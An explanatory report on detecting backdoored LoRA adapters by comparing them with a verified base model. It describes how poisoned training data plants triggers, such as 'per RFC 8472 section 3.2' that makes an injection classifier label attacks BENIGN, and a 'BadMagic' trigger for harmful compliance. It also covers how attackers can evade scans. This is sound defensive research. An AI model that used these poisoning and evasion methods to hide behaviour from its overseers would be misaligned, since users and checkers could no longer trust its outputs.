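# Scanning a LoRA adapter for backdoors by comparing it with its trusted base model

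## What an adapter is, and what a backdoor in one does

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small file of weight updates that changes how a large language model behaves. A user downloads a general-purpose model once, then attaches a different adapter for each job. People share adapters on public hubs such as Hugging Face. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 10,000 there in January 2024. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) refers to hundreds of thousands, and says users often deploy them after little more than a quick sanity check.

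An attacker can give an adapter a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input has a particular feature. Ordinary testing misses it because the testers do not know the feature. But someone who downloads an adapter can usually compare it with the public base model it was trained on top of. A scanner can run the same inputs with and without the adapter and look for inputs on which the outputs differ sharply. The suspect is the base model with the untrusted adapter attached. The reference is whatever the scanner compares it with, usually the base model alone.

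### The arithmetic of an adapter

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices. A layer takes a vector x, multiplies it by a matrix W and passes on the result. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every entry of W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze W and trained two thin matrices beside it, A and B, so that the layer computes

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

which amounts to replacing W with W + (α/r)BA. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank of the adapter, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the update.

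A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W holds 16,777,216 numbers. A rank-16 adapter for it holds 131,072, or 1/128 as many, split evenly between B and A. The product BA is also 4,096 by 4,096, so the adapter can change every entry of W, but BA responds to at most 16 independent directions in its input, and its outputs span at most 16. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues' adapter, with rank 4 on two of the matrices in each attention block, took 35 MB, compared with 350 GB for the full model.

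For scanning, the fact that the update is a separate term matters more than its size. Training starts with B at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the base, and W never changes. Removing the term (α/r)BAx leaves Wx, which is exactly what the base computes. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, a manual page for the company's PEFT library, documents a command that disables the adapter and a way to mix rows for the base and rows for the adapter in one batch. One copy of the base in memory is therefore enough to run any input with and without the adapter.

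There are exceptions, and an attacker can choose whether they apply. A download normally consists of the adapter's weights and a configuration file that names the base, but Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes an option to train entire layers alongside the low-rank matrices. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* warns that if training also updated the model's bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output), disabling the adapter will not reproduce the base's output. Some initialisation methods, including OLoRA and LoRA-GA, modify the base weights before training begins. It is therefore safer to load the reference from a trusted copy of the base than to rely on disabling the adapter.

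### A backdoored classifier

Sun and colleagues write a backdoored model as a function with two branches:

f(x) = f_clean(x) if the trigger is not in x
f(x) = f_toxic(x) if the trigger is in x

The trigger is the input feature that selects the second branch, and the payload is what the model does in that branch. A clean prompt is one without the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) lists specific token sequences, topics, and references to events after the model's training cutoff as possible triggers. Payloads range from a fixed reply to compliance with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse. One of the models built for that paper mentions whales in its answer whenever the prompt is about classical music.

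Lelle's experiment is a plainer case, and this report uses it as the running example. The adapter's stated job is to protect an application from prompt injection, which is text that tries to override the application's instructions. It sits on Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, a small open model, and labels each user prompt INJECTION or BENIGN. Lelle trained it on 546 labelled prompts. To plant the backdoor, he copied some of the injection examples, put "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of each copy (an RFC is a numbered internet standards document), changed the labels to BENIGN, and added the copies to the original training set. The phrase is the trigger and the BENIGN label is the payload, so anyone who knows the phrase can get an injection labelled as benign.

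Twenty-five poisoned training examples were enough to backdoor an adapter without lowering its accuracy on clean inputs. On a test set of 116 prompts, this adapter and one trained without poison both had a clean accuracy of 0.957 and caught the same share of the 60 real injections, 0.917. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, was 0.017 (1 of 60 injections) for the clean adapter and 1.000 (all 60) for the backdoored one.

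The exact match in accuracy comes from a single training run of each adapter, so some of it is luck. Lelle's larger sweep is stronger evidence because it used three random seeds at each poison count from 15 to 24. Mean clean accuracy stayed between 0.945 and 0.968 while mean attack success climbed from about 0.31 to 0.94. Poisoned data does not always produce a backdoor. With ten or fewer poisoned examples, the attack success rate was no higher than the clean adapter's. Whether an adapter is backdoored depends on how it behaves on triggered inputs, whatever its maker tried to do.

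A small adapter can still learn a backdoor alongside its stated task, although a low rank limits this somewhat. At rank 8, 25 poisoned examples gave a mean attack success of 0.528, while at ranks 16 and 32 the attack worked every time. Performance on the stated task barely changed with rank. A larger base model was more vulnerable. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, five poisoned examples were enough to produce 58% attack success.

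### What the attacker and the scanner control

Lelle's threat model, which defines what the attacker can and cannot do, suits a scan that compares an adapter with its base. The attacker chooses the training data, training procedure and loss function, writes the adapter's public description, and can test the adapter as often as they like before release. The attacker cannot change the user's software. Nor can they change the base, because its weights are public and anyone can check them against a published hash.

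The scanner has the base weights, the adapter weights and the adapter's stated task, and can run any input, but it is not given the training data, the trigger or the payload. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume much the same. Lelle also allows the scanner an optional second adapter for the same task that is known to be clean. That would be a better reference than the base, but most people who download an adapter will not have one.

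Two of these assumptions strongly affect whether the scan works. The base has to be clean, because if it already contained a backdoor, both suspect and reference would respond to the trigger and the comparison would not reveal it. Control over the loss function lets the attacker train the adapter to evade the scan, for instance by penalising it whenever it moves away from the base on clean prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained such a variant of every backdoor they studied.

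### Measuring how far two outputs part

Divergence measures how much the suspect model's output differs from the reference model's on the same input. Scanners use several such measures, and the differences between their results are informative.

Label flip rate, the crudest measure, is the share of prompts on which the two models give different final answers. It requires only those answers and suits classifiers. Lelle uses a similar measure, the share of known injections that the suspect model labels BENIGN when a candidate phrase is put in front of them. This version needs no reference model because the correct labels are already known.

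Before a model picks its next token (a word or a piece of one), it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the suspect's logit for a token minus the reference's, and it shows how far the adapter has raised or lowered that token's score. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so for a classifier with two labels, the gap between the labels' logits is more stable, as is the change in that gap from reference to suspect.

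Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, puts the whole next-token distribution into one figure. With q(t) for the suspect's probability of token t and p(t) for the reference's,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(t) ln( q(t) / p(t) )

summed over the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows when the suspect favours tokens that the reference thought unlikely.

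Suppose that on some prompt the base gives INJECTION 0.9 and BENIGN 0.1, and the suspect gives 0.05 and 0.95. The KL divergence is then 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.9) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.1), which is −0.14 + 2.14, or about 2.0 nats. Swapping the two models gives about 2.4, so a scanner has to use the same direction every time. The table compares this case with two milder ones. The probabilities are invented for illustration, and the base gives 0.9 and 0.1 in all three cases.

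| Suspect's INJECTION / BENIGN | Label flips? | Shift of the logit gap towards BENIGN | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 / 0.05 | no | −0.75 | 0.02 |
| 0.60 / 0.40 | no | +1.79 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 / 0.95 | yes | +5.14 | 1.99 |

The middle row shows why probabilities are useful. The label has not changed, so the flip rate misses the effect, but the suspect now gives the payload a much higher probability. A search that works by small improvements needs this kind of signal to tell whether a candidate phrase is getting closer to the trigger.

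Using KL divergence also doesn't require guessing the payload. If a trigger makes the suspect model begin its reply with a word to which the base model gave a one-in-a-million chance, the KL divergence approaches 13.8 nats whatever the word is. But the result depends on which token positions the scanner checks. One of the backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues built answers the question normally and brings up whales only after the first sentence, so the distribution over the first token may hardly change.

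### Honest adapters diverge too

Clean adapters are meant to change the base model's outputs, so a large divergence is not enough to identify a backdoor. For example, a clean adapter trained to classify injections changes the base's answers wherever the base was wrong. A scanner that flags every disagreement will therefore flag every useful adapter.

The ideal reference for the suspect adapter is f_clean in *PEFTGuard*'s two-branch formula, the same adapter as it would have been without the poison. The scanner has only the base model, which differs from f_clean by everything the adapter legitimately learned. This makes the backdoor hard to spot in the running example, because its payload, BENIGN, is one of the two answers the classifier is supposed to give. On a single prompt, the backdoor looks like an ordinary mistake.

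There is some evidence that backdoors add to the drift. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B with six adapted versions, one trained on a clean task and five carrying different backdoors. It measures how far each adapter moves the refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activations associated with refusing a request. The clean adapter moved it moderately, and all five backdoored adapters moved it substantially more. This is encouraging, but one clean adapter is little evidence of how widely clean adapters vary, and the measurement covers internal activations, not outputs.

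Petrowitsch and colleagues argue that a method that compares a fine-tuned model only with its base cannot distinguish a backdoor from the other effects of fine-tuning. They therefore trained matched control models on the same prompts as the backdoored ones, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two of their results had looked like detections in comparisons with the base alone, but the controls showed that they were not. A scanner should therefore look for a large divergence that appears when the input contains a specific feature and that the adapter's stated task does not explain.

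In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) argue that testing with inputs is impractical for screening thousands of adapters when nobody knows the trigger. Instead of running the model, they compute 20 statistics from each adapter's weights and feed them to a simple classifier. They report 100% accuracy on unseen adapters for three families of base model. This kind of score takes little compute, but it does not identify the trigger or the payload, and Lelle's weight statistic lost most of its power on a larger base model.

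Among methods that run the model, a standalone scan uses only the suspect. Differential probing runs chosen inputs through both the suspect and a reference, then ranks the inputs by how much the two models diverge on them. Trigger inversion reconstructs a trigger by optimising an input until the hidden behaviour appears. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that its usual form requires knowing the target output or trying the possible targets one by one.

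A trusted base seems most useful for removing the need to know the payload, because a scanner can search for prompts that make the suspect model behave differently from the base. The comparison also filters out the base's own quirks, since a prompt that makes both models misbehave is not counted. However, the adapter's legitimate training also makes it differ from the base, and the search may settle on one of those differences. Nor does the base reduce the number of possible triggers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^40 strings of eight tokens, and a backdoor that stays inactive on clean prompts stays inactive on nearly all of them. Does a trusted base make the trigger easier to find than a standalone scan would, or only easier to recognise once found?

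## Setting up a fair comparison

Differences in output can be attributed to the adapter only if nothing else differs between the two runs, so most of the preparation goes into ruling out other causes.

### Finding and verifying the base

PEFT saves an adapter as a weights file, a README and a configuration file called adapter_config.json. As Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* explains, the configuration has one field for the base model's name and another for its revision, meaning the exact version. Both fields are optional, and Hugging Face's own sample files leave the revision blank. The user then normally gets whichever version of the base is current when they load it.

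The adapter's author writes this file, which leaves a gap in Lelle's threat model because an attacker who cannot alter the public base can still enter the name of a modified copy. The scanner should therefore treat the name as unverified, download the base from the organisation that made it, and check that the hash of each weight file matches the one in that organisation's repository. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any byte changes.

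A mismatch can have a harmless cause. Lelle trained his adapters on a copy of Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct from Unsloth, a maker of fine-tuning software. Unsloth had quantised the model (rounded its weights to fewer bits), so the copy cannot match Qwen's own files. The scanner can quantise the official weights with the same recipe and compare the results, or attach the adapter to the official weights and check that it still does its stated job. The second method is easier, but its verdict covers the adapter only on the official base, so a user who deploys the adapter on Unsloth's copy is still trusting that copy.

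### What else the download changes

The weights file is in either the newer safetensors format or Python's older pickle format, which has the extension .bin and can run code while it loads. A scanner should accept only safetensors files, or open .bin files on an isolated machine.

Some configuration settings do more than add a low-rank update. The table lists the ones that most affect a scan, with descriptions based on Hugging Face's PEFT documentation.

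| Setting | Effect | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| modules_to_save | Ships retrained copies of whole layers | Compare each copy with the base's layer |
| trainable_token_indices | Retrains the input vectors of chosen tokens | Test those tokens early as possible triggers |
| layer_replication | Repeats some of the base's layers | Build the reference with the same repeats |
| use_rslora | Scales the update by α/√r instead of α/r | Load with PEFT, not custom code |
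| alora_invocation_tokens | Turns the adapter on only from a given token sequence onwards | Put the sequence in every prompt |

Small oversights here can ruin a scan. At Lelle's settings, with r and α both 16, the usual scale is 1 and the use_rslora scale is 4, so code that ignored the flag would run an adapter trained with it at a quarter of its strength. Omitting the invocation sequence, covered in the last row of the table, is worse. PEFT does not add the sequence to prompts automatically, and without it the suspect computes exactly what the base computes, so the scan would report no divergence anywhere.

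Embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model, need a separate check. LoRA normally leaves them unchanged, but adapters sometimes contain a full embedding layer for innocent reasons. In the forum thread *Addition of lm_head and embed_tokens layers to the lora adapter*, a user fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B found the embedding and output layers in the saved adapter because the training run had resized the embedding. The scanner can subtract the base model's embedding from the adapter's, row by row. If only a few rows differ, their tokens are good early candidates for the trigger. If the author retrained the whole layer, most rows will differ and the check won't help much.

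An adapter can also add new tokens. The base model has no trained embeddings for them, so even if the scanner enlarges the base's embedding matrix to make room, the base's output on those tokens is meaningless. The scan therefore has to check new tokens without comparing against the base.

Many adapter downloads include a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and a chat template, a short script that wraps the user's message in the format the model expects. A template can contain conditions, so an attacker could write one that inserts extra text only when a certain phrase appears. Running both models with that template would hide the attack, because both would receive the inserted text. Before running anything, whoever does the scan should compare the template and tokenizer with the base model maker's versions as plain text and read any differences.

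### Holding the rest equal

The simplest way to give both models the same input is to apply the template and tokenizer once and send the resulting token IDs to both. The template should match the adapter's training format. Lelle's adapters expect Qwen's chat template with a fixed system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's message) that tells the model to classify the message.

Decoding, the step that turns probabilities into text, should be greedy, so that the model always picks the most probable token. Hugging Face lists other settings that change outputs from run to run. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, has to be off. The adapter should stay separate from the base model, because merging it into quantised weights adds rounding errors.

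Numerical precision can affect the comparison. BF16 and FP16 both store a number in 16 bits, but BF16 covers a wider range and FP16 keeps more digits. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters on three benchmarks in both formats, on identical hardware. Between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different outputs. A scanner that loaded the suspect in one format and the reference in the other could therefore find that most prompts diverge even if the adapter had no effect.

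### The noise floor

Even with identical settings, the base model can give different outputs for the same prompt. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects the result. GPU software chooses that order partly based on the shape of the batch, the group of prompts it processes together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that a prompt can therefore get slightly different token scores alone than in a batch. When the top two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and that can change the rest of the output.

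Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of the variation in hosted models' outputs to changing batch sizes. The lab sent the same request to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, according to msuiche's blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. The outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, so a scanner that compares the first few tokens is much less affected by this noise than one that compares long answers.

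The effect on probabilities is usually small. In BF16, a logit between 16 and 32 can only take values 0.125 apart. Suppose two labels are exactly tied and rounding moves one of them by a single step. The label may flip, but the KL divergence is only about 0.002 nats, a tenth of the mildest case in the table of the previous section. Rounding errors from earlier layers can add to this, which is why the scanner should measure the noise on its own hardware:

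1. Run the base on the full prompt set and save the next-token probabilities.
2. Shuffle the prompts into different batches, change the batch size, and run the base again.
3. Compute the chosen divergence between the two runs for every prompt and keep all the values, since a search will later pick out the largest.
4. Attach a newly created, untrained adapter, whose B matrix is zero, and repeat. This checks the adapter code, and the result should stay within the noise.

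Repeating an identical batch is a poor test because it usually produces exactly the same numbers. The batches in the later search will vary because they will mix inputs of many lengths.

If the noise is too high, the scanner can use FP32, which stores each number in 32 bits. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared accuracy under greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and found almost no variation in FP32. FP32 needs twice the memory of a 16-bit format, about 6 GB instead of 3 GB for the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Larger models may need software that keeps the order of operations the same for every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for such a mode, compared with 61.5% for Thinking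 Machines Lab's original version.

Du and Khan tried a fix that needs less compute, recomputing only the final layer in FP32 when the top two tokens are close. On one type of GPU, it raised exact agreement by 22 to 36 percentage points, but the benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more, so it is poorly suited to a search over thousands of inputs.

### Choosing the prompts

Prompts on the adapter's declared task show what the adapter legitimately learned and how far it normally moves the base. They also make good carriers, the ordinary prompts into which the scanner later inserts candidate triggers. In the running example, only the real injections, half of the task's prompts, work as carriers. The adapter already labels harmless messages BENIGN, so adding the trigger to them changes nothing visible. Because the payload is unknown to the scanner, it needs carriers for every answer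 the adapter can give. Ideally, the adapter classifies these carriers with confidence, so that noise alone won't flip its answers.

Off-task prompts show changes that the adapter's stated job does not explain. Classifying injections does not require a model to be more willing to help with a crime, for example, so the set should include requests that the base refuses. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained the word BadMagic. It complied with 73% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 5% when it was absent. A 5% compliance rate would probably be detectable with a few hundred refused requests, provided the base's own rate is close to zero.

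Varied prompts help most when the trigger is a topic. The same paper's classical-music backdoor made the model mention whales in response to 79% of new prompts about classical music, so a single question about a composer would probably set it off. A scanner that asks a few questions on each of several hundred subjects, including public figures, has a fair chance of finding such a trigger without guessing it. It has almost no chance of finding a rare phrase like "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", however many ordinary questions it asks.

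Generic text, such as passages from web pages, takes the least compute to scan with because neither model has to generate anything. The scanner feeds each passage to both models and compares their next-token probabilities at every position, so one passage yields dozens of measurements. This can reveal a slight general rise in the probability of payload words, even where the suspect model never outputs them. It usually won't reveal the trigger, and an attacker can train the adapter to remove the rise.

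### Choosing the reference

The default is to compare the suspect with the base alone, giving both exactly the same input. This requires nothing extra, but for some adapters the stated task by itself makes the two models diverge hugely on nearly every prompt. For example, if the author trained a classifier on messages with no instruction, the base will answer each message conversationally while the suspect prints a label.

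Giving the base a task instruction removes most of that difference in format. In Lelle's setup, the system prompt already contains the instruction, so both models are prompted to classify. For an adapter trained without an instruction, both ways of adding one have drawbacks. If only the base gets the instruction, the inputs differ, and some of the divergence will come from the wording. Adding it to both inputs takes the suspect outside its training format, which might weaken a backdoor. Comparing only the logits of the two labels is a useful compromise, since it ignores how likely the base is to output something else.

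Comparing a suspect adapter with a clean one for the same task isolates the backdoor best, because the effects of the shared task cancel out, leaving those of the poison and chance differences in training. Whoever runs the scan normally has to train the clean adapter, which takes labelled data and computing time. Small tasks need little computing time. Lelle's adapters trained for 200 steps of 16 examples each, about six passes over the 546 prompts. Data can be harder to get, because many adapters come without a public dataset.

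The comparison needs several clean adapters, trained with different random seeds, to show how much disagreement to expect from training variation alone. In Lelle's first sweep, four adapters trained with no poison, or too little for a working backdoor, each got three to five of the 116 test prompts wrong. Two of them could disagree on as many as nine prompts, or 8%, though neither had a working backdoor. A matched control would be better, but the scanner can't build one without knowing the trigger.

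### How setup errors appear in the results

If the suspect diverges from the base on everything, including generic text, the base is probably wrong. Models from the same family often have matrices of the same size, so an adapter for the instruction-tuned version of a model can load onto the plain version without an error. On the wrong base, the suspect will usually do its stated job badly too, so you can catch the mistake by comparing its accuracy with the figure in the README.

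If the suspect's outputs never differ from the base's, the adapter probably isn't running. Hugging Face describes the common mistake of loading a trained adapter with get_peft_model, which creates a new one. The suspect is then just the base model, and the scan will pass any adapter, however malicious. A missing invocation sequence has the same effect. Before trusting a scan that finds no differences, the scanner should confirm that the suspect does its declared task better than the base, or at least differently.

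If the base model is poisoned, the comparison still looks normal. The adapter's legitimate changes show up as usual, and both models respond to the base's trigger in the same way. The hash check is the main protection, but it only shows that the file is the one the maker published, so this method cannot find a backdoor that was already in that file.

Some people publish a merged model, with the adapter already added into the base's weights. The scanner can't switch the adapter off, but if the base is known, it can load both models and compare them, which takes twice the memory. It can also test a candidate base by subtracting its weights from the merged model's. With the right base, layers the adapter didn't touch should match apart from rounding, and the differences in the others should have low rank. With the wrong base, nearly every matrix will differ. If no candidate fits, there is no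 reference, and only a standalone scan is possible.

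## Testing a fixed list of possible triggers

Once the base is verified and the carriers are chosen, the simplest scan is to list phrases that might be triggers and try each one. In a single-author preprint from May 2026, Lelle built such a scan for his injection classifiers and measured how well it worked. He puts a candidate phrase p in front of each of the 60 injections in the test set and records the flip rate r_p, the share that the suspect model then labels BENIGN.

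Lelle's list has 21 phrases. One is the real trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", and five more cite other RFCs. Five cite other technical authorities, such as ISO standards or OWASP, a web security project. The last ten are five strings of rare words and five plain claims of authority. A full scan takes 21 × 60 = 1,260 short classifications. Lelle included the real trigger as a check, and later repeated the scan without it because a real scanner would not have it on its list.

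### Two numbers from one list

Lelle reduces the 21 flip rates to two statistics:

outlier_gap = (highest r_p) − (mean of all r_p)
mean_attack_rate = mean of all r_p

The mean attack rate is the average flip rate across the phrases on the list, and the outlier gap is the highest flip rate minus that average. So the two always add up to the highest flip rate.

Suppose a narrow backdoor gives one phrase on the list a flip rate of x, and the other 20 phrases never flip anything. The mean attack rate is then x/21, and the outlier gap is 20x/21. Lelle's alarm thresholds for this list are 0.025 for the gap and 0.009 for the mean. The gap crosses its threshold once x passes 0.026, which takes two flipped injections out of 60. The mean needs x to reach 0.19, or 12 flipped injections, because the other 20 phrases dilute it. Adding more phrases that don't trigger the backdoor would dilute it further.

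If the backdoor is so broad that every phrase on the list flips every injection, the highest rate equals the mean, so the outlier gap is zero even though the mean attack rate is 1. None of Lelle's adapters went that far, but his 7-billion-parameter models moved in that direction. As the number of poisoned examples rose from 20 to 50, the outlier gap fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and the mean attack rate rose from 0.15 to 0.29, because the backdoor had started to respond to more of the list, not because it had weakened.

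### One adapter worked through

To illustrate, the table gives results for the adapter trained on 25 poisoned examples, using the full list and two shortened ones. This adapter's accuracy on clean inputs exactly matched the clean adapter's. Each highest flip rate is the sum of the values in the other two columns.

| List | Phrases | Highest flip rate | Mean attack rate | Outlier gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
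| Full | 21 | 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| Without the trigger | 20 | 0.98 | 0.265 | 0.718 |
| Without any RFC phrase | 15 | 0.38 | 0.066 | 0.318 |

A mean of 0.300 over 21 phrases gives a total of 6.3. The trigger contributes 1.0, and the 15 phrases that don't mention an RFC contribute about 1.0 together. The other five RFC phrases therefore contribute about 4.3, an average of 0.86 each. Someone who had never seen the trigger but had put any of those five on the list would probably have found this backdoor.

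On the full list, the clean adapter had an outlier gap of 0.015 and a mean attack rate of 0.002, which means the best phrase flipped only one injection. The clean adapter missed 5 of the 60 injections with no prefix but only 1 of the 60 with the trigger phrase in front, so an out-of-place phrase seems, if anything, to make it more likely to flag an injection.

The highest-ranked phrase may not be the trigger. In an adapter trained on 15 poisoned examples, the trigger flipped 25% of injections, but another RFC phrase flipped 28%, so the highest flip rate stayed the same when Lelle removed the trigger from the list. A scan like this can show that something changes the adapter's behavior without identifying the exact string the attacker chose.

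### Results on 34 adapters

Lelle then ran the scan on 34 adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Four were clean, each trained with a different random seed. The other 30 came from his sweep, which varied the number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24, so many of them have backdoors that work only some of the time.

He reports the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.000 is perfect separation. He also sets each threshold at the highest score of any clean adapter, so none of the four is flagged, and counts how many poisoned adapters exceed it. Four clean adapters are too few to set a threshold for adapters in general.

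| List | Outlier gap: AUC | Caught | Mean attack rate: AUC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (21 phrases) | 1.000 | 30 of 30 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| Without the trigger (20) | 1.000 | 30 of 30 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| Without any RFC phrase (15) | 0.908 | 25 of 30 | 0.925 | 26 of 30 |

Removing the trigger from the list did not reduce detection. Removing related phrases reduced it to 25 or 26 of 30 adapters, depending on the statistic, which is still a high share for a list with no phrase resembling the trigger's most distinctive part. All the missed adapters had 15 to 19 poisoned examples, the range in which the attack itself is unreliable. Lelle names six adapters that at least one statistic missed. The outlier gap missed five and the mean attack rate missed four, so both missed three, and a scanner that raised an alarm on either would have caught 27.

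The thresholds are very low. Lelle first picked 0.10 for the outlier gap by hand, which would have cut the detection rate to about 80% when the list lacked the trigger. The calibrated value is 0.025, the gap a clean adapter gets when one phrase flips two of its 60 injections and the list averages 0.008. One flipped injection changes a phrase's rate by 0.017, so the margin between clean and suspicious is about one flip, and rounding noise of the kind described in the previous section could cause one. More carriers would help more than a finer threshold. With 600 injections per phrase, one flip would change the rate by less than 0.002.

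### What the backdoor responds to

The list without RFC phrases does worse because of what the adapter learned from its poisoned examples. Lelle had expected it to learn a general pattern, such as a technical authority followed by a section number, which would be a compact rule for a low-rank update to store. He tested this with 42 phrases in ten categories. The table gives the average flip rate for some of the categories on the adapters with 25 and 50 poisoned examples.

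| Phrase type | 25 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The trigger with changed case, spacing or punctuation | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| A different RFC, with a section number | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| An RFC without a section number | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| ISO, OWASP, CWE or NIST, with a section number | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| A section number alone | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Rare words | 0.03 | 0.03 |

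The model learned to produce the payload in response to the token RFC followed by a number. Dropping the section number barely weakens the effect, but replacing RFC with ISO or NIST removes most of it, even if the section number stays. An attacker could therefore trigger the backdoor with "see RFC 2119", which did not appear in the training data, but "see ISO 27001 section 4.2.1" would usually fail.

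The weaker adapters had learned something closer to the exact trigger string. With 20 poisoned examples, the trigger flipped 53% of injections, while other RFC citations with section numbers flipped only 26%. With 25 examples, other RFCs worked 92% as well as the trigger. Strings similar to the trigger are therefore most useful against strong backdoors, although in this sweep they were enough to catch every adapter.

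The outcome therefore depends on which phrases are on the list. One RFC phrase covers thousands of possible triggers, since the RFC number and section hardly matter. But a tester who suspects technical citations could try ISO, OWASP, CWE and NIST and leave out RFCs. That list would still have caught the strongest of these backdoors, because a phrase citing ISO 27001 Annex A flipped 35% to 38% of injections on the adapters with 25 and 50 poisoned examples. Lelle attributes this to a weak secondary feature that the model learned alongside the RFC token. A scanner can't rely on this, because a different trigger might not leave such a feature.

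### A trigger with no relatives on the list

Lelle also tried the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X", which is about twice as long as the RFC phrase, uses mostly common words and reads like an attempt at social engineering. He trained three clean adapters and three with 25 poisoned examples. The trigger flipped 67%, 82% and 90% of injections on the three poisoned adapters, so the backdoor was somewhat weaker than with the RFC phrase, but quite usable.

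Here the backdoor did not depend on a single token. In one adapter, the exact phrase had a flip rate of 82%. Changing A7X to A7Z or "authorized" to "approved" lowered the rate only to 78%, while writing everything in capitals lowered it to 42%. Every other category on the list stayed at or below 0.03 on all three adapters, including claims of authority, which this trigger most resembles in meaning.

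With the trigger and three near copies on the list, the outlier gaps of the poisoned adapters were between 0.64 and 0.83, far above the threshold. Once Lelle removed those four phrases and the RFC phrases, the gaps fell to 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031. A clean adapter scored 0.029, so the outlier gap could no longer distinguish the poisoned adapters from the clean one.

The mean attack rate was still slightly higher for the poisoned adapters (0.014, 0.008 and 0.019) than for the clean one (0.004). At the earlier threshold of 0.008, two of the three poisoned adapters raise an alarm and the third is at the threshold. Lelle reads this as weak generalisation to other phrases. But the counts are small. About 25 phrases remained on this list, which makes 1,500 classifications, so the clean adapter flipped about 6 injections and the poisoned ones between 12 and 29. Lelle also compares them with only one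 clean adapter, and clean adapters could easily differ from one another by that much.

Another problem is that Lelle's threshold, taken literally, gives a false alarm on the same clean adapter with this experiment's full list of 45 phrases. The adapter's outlier gap was 0.031, above the 0.025 he had calibrated. Two flipped injections on one phrase are enough to cause this, and a longer list is more likely to contain such a phrase.

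A list covering RFCs, security standards, role-play prompts and claims of authority would miss this backdoor, even though it would seem reasonable to most testers. An attacker who reads a published list can also choose a trigger that isn't on it. Lelle concludes that it is still an open question how to build a list with good coverage, and points to methods that actively search for the trigger.

### Other base models

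The scan carried over to other base models without retuning. Lelle trained the same kind of adapter on Qwen 2.5 7B and applied the 0.025 threshold from the 1.5B model, using the list without the trigger. The clean adapter's outlier gap was 0.016, close to the 0.015 he had measured on the smaller model. The gaps for six poisoned adapters ranged from 0.38 to 0.85. This margin looks comfortable, but he tested only one adapter at each poison count, so it is unknown how much the gap varies among adapters with the same count.

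On Llama 3.2 1B, from a different model family, he tested one clean adapter and three trained with 25 poisoned examples. The scan classified all four correctly. Even the weakest backdoor, which the trigger activated less than a third of the time, had an outlier gap of 0.17 and a mean attack rate of 0.15.

The Llama adapters, however, had learned from the same poisoned data to tie the payload to the first token of the trigger. Citations of other RFCs flipped only 21% to 26% of injections on the two strong adapters, fewer than citations of ISO or NIST did. When Lelle sorted his phrases by their opening letters, those starting with "per" flipped 84% to 90% of injections, and the rest flipped 6% to 10%. Writing PER in capitals mostly broke the effect. The phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which he had included as a harmless string of rare words, flipped 85% to 90%, because Llama's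 tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into pieces that begin with the same token.

The list without RFC phrases, the hardest test on Qwen, was therefore easy on Llama, where 9 of its 25 phrases began with the triggering token. Removing the RFC phrases hardly changed the outlier gaps of the two strong adapters. Coverage depends on which part of the trigger the model learns to respond to during training, and Lelle cannot yet explain why this was RFC in one family and "per" in the other. The attacker doesn't directly control this either, and a backdoor that fires on every message beginning with "per" is easier for a scanner or an ordinary user to discover by chance.

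### The statistic that needs no phrases

Lelle also looked for signs of the backdoor in the weights alone, which would remove the need for a list. For each matrix that the adapter modifies, he computes

‖BA‖ / √(dk)

where ‖BA‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and d and k are the numbers of rows and columns. The result is the typical size of an entry in the update. Qwen 2.5 1.5B has 196 such matrices, and his statistic is the standard deviation of the 196 values. It takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

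On the same 34 adapters, its AUC was 1.000, meaning every poisoned adapter had a higher value than every clean one, including the six that the list without RFC phrases had missed. The gap was small, since the highest clean value was 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ and the lowest poisoned value was 1.062 × 10⁻⁴.

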